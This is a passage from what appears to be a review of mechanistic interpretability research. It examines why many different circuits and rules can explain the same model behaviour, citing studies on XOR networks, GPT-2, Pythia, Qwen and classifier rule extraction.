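Other findings did replicate. Retrieval appeared sooner when the old value was repeated more often. With three copies, it appeared after an average of 4,220 to 6,100 training steps, depending on the seed, compared with 740 to 1,180 steps for eight copies and about 400 for twelve. Within a single model, documents with more copies of the old value usually produced a stronger response to the edit, in whichever direction that model already leaned (65 of the 75 runs). The training data therefore reliably affected when retrieval formed and how strongly repetition mattered, but not whether repetition helped or hurt a value.

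### Several explanations of one behaviour

A rule can predict every choice a model makes without showing how the model computes it. A model that answers with the latest value of x might attend to the last assignment, or it might mark each earlier assignment as out of date and copy the one that remains. Both methods give the same answer to every prompt, so editing prompts cannot distinguish them, and doing so requires looking inside the model. Internal evidence can also fit more than one description.

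In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this with networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways, such as "either input but not both" or "the first input without the second, or the second without the first".

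Working from the network to the algorithm, the researchers removed every possible combination of parts and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical step that fitted its activity, and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit. Working in the other direction, they started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's steps when their activity was swapped between inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

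As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that learned several logical functions at once had fewer interpretations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Choosing the simplest circuit did not narrow the interpretations to one.

These totals overstate the disagreement about rules, because the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so a wrong description has few chances to fail. A language model has many more possible inputs, but also many more parts.

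In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of multiplicity in GPT-2 on the indirect object task, where the model chooses between names like Mary and John. They searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with all others set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. With either set, the model gave the right name the higher probability every time. A third set had only three connections, and for each of the three, the search found other good sets that didn't include it.

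This is strong evidence against speaking of "the" circuit for a task, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 normally runs two separate mechanisms. Setting about 96% of the connections to zero puts the model in a state it never otherwise enters, and the search selects sets of connections that happen to work in that state. A circuit can also reach perfect accuracy by getting only the sign of the logit difference right, even if the value differs from the full model's.

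Different-looking circuits may also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, where "A B C D … A B C" continues with D. They obtained different circuits for common and rare tokens. But when they ran each circuit on every kind of token, the connections specific to one kind helped with the others too, so the difference between the circuits does not show that the models copy rare tokens in a special way. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most token groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

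To check that this test could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on two rules. With one cue, the model had to copy from the prompt, and with another it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised pairing. The test found the difference in the six models where removing parts had already confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Running a circuit on inputs that should need another rule is therefore more informative than comparing lists of parts. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits are not always interchangeable. Varying seven reasonable choices in the analysis produced circuits that functioned differently.

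Some descriptions differ without conflicting because they apply at different levels of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that one circuit can have a separate valid interpretation at each level. The rival accounts of addition differ partly because they describe it at different levels.

### Narrowing down the explanations

Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts a model's behavior and lets people change it. Such an explanation is enough for someone who wants to correct an error, but not for someone who wants to know whether the model took the latest value or the rarest.

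*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study whose standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper recommends also running an interpretability method on a network with random weights, because an explanation that appears there too is poor evidence about the trained model. When several explanations fit equally well, it recommends reporting all of them.

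The paper also separates two reasons why more than one explanation can fit. Sometimes there is too little evidence, and it helps to allow only simple explanations. In other cases the network has several parts that could each produce the answer, as with GPT-2's backup heads. The main remedy then is more targeted interventions, since each one may rule out a wrong explanation, while asking the model fewer questions never can.

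Even with many interventions, researchers need to limit which explanations they allow. To test whether a model uses an algorithm, they need a translation between the algorithm's variables and the model's internal values. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently flexible translation can match any network to any algorithm. A match is therefore little evidence that the model uses the algorithm unless the translation is simple, for example one that maps a variable to a direction in the residual stream.

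The kind of intervention also matters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to help it answer two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the logit difference between the options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result carried over to reworded and new questions. But replacing the neurons' values with those from a different capital question changed almost nothing, even when that question had the other letter as its answer. The values were nearly constant across questions, so the model needed these neurons, but they didn't carry the information about which option was correct.

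In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions with an intermediate step, such as one that goes from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. He chose groups of 12 neurons and gave them the values they had on the simpler question, whose answer is France. Across three small models, this made the intermediate answer score higher than the final one in 28 of 32 cases. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse the preference. A successful intervention can thus predict a new choice, which is good evidence about what information the neurons affect, but it doesn't show that those neurons are the only ones that matter.

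### Heads that respond to the balance of evidence

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) tried to find parts of Pythia-410M that respond to how much evidence supports each answer. Their prompts contained 200 letters, all B or C, followed by 50 As and a request to choose between two words, such as "various" and "successful", neither of which was correct. They compared prompts containing 50 Bs and 150 Cs with prompts containing 150 Bs and 50 Cs, and measured how much the logit difference between the two words changed.

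The researchers ranked attention heads by how much their direct contribution to the logit difference changed. They then built small sets from the top of the list by testing heads together, both by removing the heads' outputs and by replacing them with averages from prompts with the opposite counts. They did this separately for four ways of ordering the letters. Removing the chosen sets of 1 to 12 heads eliminated 65.5% to 91.6% of the counts' effect, while removing random heads from the same layers eliminated 2.0% to 6.9%. The chosen heads also mattered for counts that the researchers had not used to select them.

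A harder test used ordinary language. The model read 16 reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and answered whether more of them supported one state than the other. Removing eight heads chosen using only letter prompts with yes and no as the answers lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for removing random heads.

The heads evidently do something useful for both tasks, but the evidence does not establish that they follow a rule like "choose the side with more support". A mechanism that simply counted letters should not depend on their order, but changing the order while keeping the counts the same also moved the logit difference, by 0.3 to 1.8. Heads chosen for one ordering did not always work for another. In some cases, replacing their outputs reproduced the effect of the counts less accurately than leaving the model unchanged.

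### Rules for when a neuron matters

In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) attached a written rule to each influential part of a model. They asked three models to add, subtract, multiply and divide numbers below 300. A neuron here is one entry of the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream. They replaced one neuron at a time with its average value while the model wrote its answer, and recorded which answers changed between right and wrong.

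For each influential entry, a program then searched for a rule that predicted when this would happen. It could use properties such as "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200", many of them suggested by a language model. The researchers scored the rules by Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing, and counted those that reached 0.70.

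| Model | Correct answers | Influential entries | Good rules, tested on new problems | Good rules, fitted and scored on all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 41 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 10 |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 224 |

Rules that predict new cases are better evidence than labels someone attaches after looking at examples. But the two right-hand columns differ a lot, so the number of good rules depends heavily on how one fits and scores them. GPT-J's influential entries also mostly concern the 2.0% of problems it answers correctly.

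The search for influential entries tests them in groups to save time. A full search of one set of candidates in Qwen2-7B found 160 entries that could turn right answers into wrong ones. The grouped search found 120 of these, including all 48 of the strongest, with about 2% of the work. It found only 11 of the 168 entries that could turn wrong answers into right ones.

Each rule describes when the model depends on an entry, which is more specific than a rule about the model's answers, but it doesn't show what the entry computes. If replacing an entry causes errors whenever the result is between 175 and 200, the entry may represent that range or supply something else that later layers need for those problems.

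### Predicting a classifier without describing it

In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for one short rule that reproduces all the decisions of a trained text classifier. They used versions of Qwen3.5-0.8B trained for six two-way tasks, including detecting spam, sarcasm and toxic comments. They used a relative of the logit lens to decode the middle and later layers into vocabulary words at each word of the input. Each decoded word became a yes-or-no variable for whether it appeared anywhere in the readout. They kept the words that best separated the classifier's decisions and gave each one a positive or negative weight.

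A rule with one variable agreed with the classifier on 76.7% of new inputs, and a rule with 16 variables agreed on 88.8%. The same kind of rule based on 16 words in the text itself agreed on 71.7%. For "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", three of the sentiment rule's words, "amazing", "bad" and "worse", appeared in the readout, although only "bad" is in the sentence. The two negative words outweighed the positive one, so the rule labeled the comment negative, as the classifier did.

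The rule and the classifier could agree often simply because both are usually right, so the 281 inputs that the classifier got wrong are a better test. The rule matched the classifier's answer on 66.2% of them, compared with 50.9% for the rule based on words in the text. But when Gao and colleagues recalculated the weights to predict the correct answers instead, the rule still matched the classifier on 63.7% of them. The rule's ability to predict these errors therefore comes mostly from the choice of variables, and little from fitting the weights to the classifier's decisions.

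They also used the rule to predict the effect of an edit. For each input, they found the variable with the largest influence on the rule's score and deleted the words where it appeared in the readout. On average, this moved the classifier's logit difference in the predicted direction 12 percentage points more often than deleting the same number of random words. In one toxic comment, the variable "hate" came from the words "dark" and "shameless". Deleting both moved the difference from +7.00 to −6.13 and reversed the decision. Since deleting a word can change many internal values at once, these results are stronger evidence for the rule's predictions than for the role of any single variable.

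A final experiment distinguished predicting the classifier's decisions from describing how it computes them. Gao and colleagues kept the 16-variable rules fixed but trained a small text model to supply the variables' values, so the rules no longer needed the classifier. In one version, they trained the small model only to reproduce the values found inside the classifier. In the other, they also trained it to match the classifier's decisions. F1 measures how well the small model reproduced the values, with 1 as a perfect score.

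| Source of the 16 values | Agreement with the classifier | F1 for the internal values |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own layers | 88.8% | 1 by definition |
| Text model trained on the values | 91.1% | 0.686 |
| Text model trained on the values and decisions | 93.3% | 0.655 |

The rules predicted the classifier's choices best when the values they were given matched the classifier's internal values least. The last text model got all 16 values right on 17% of inputs, but when its errors changed a rule's score, they moved the score towards the classifier's decision 91% of the time.
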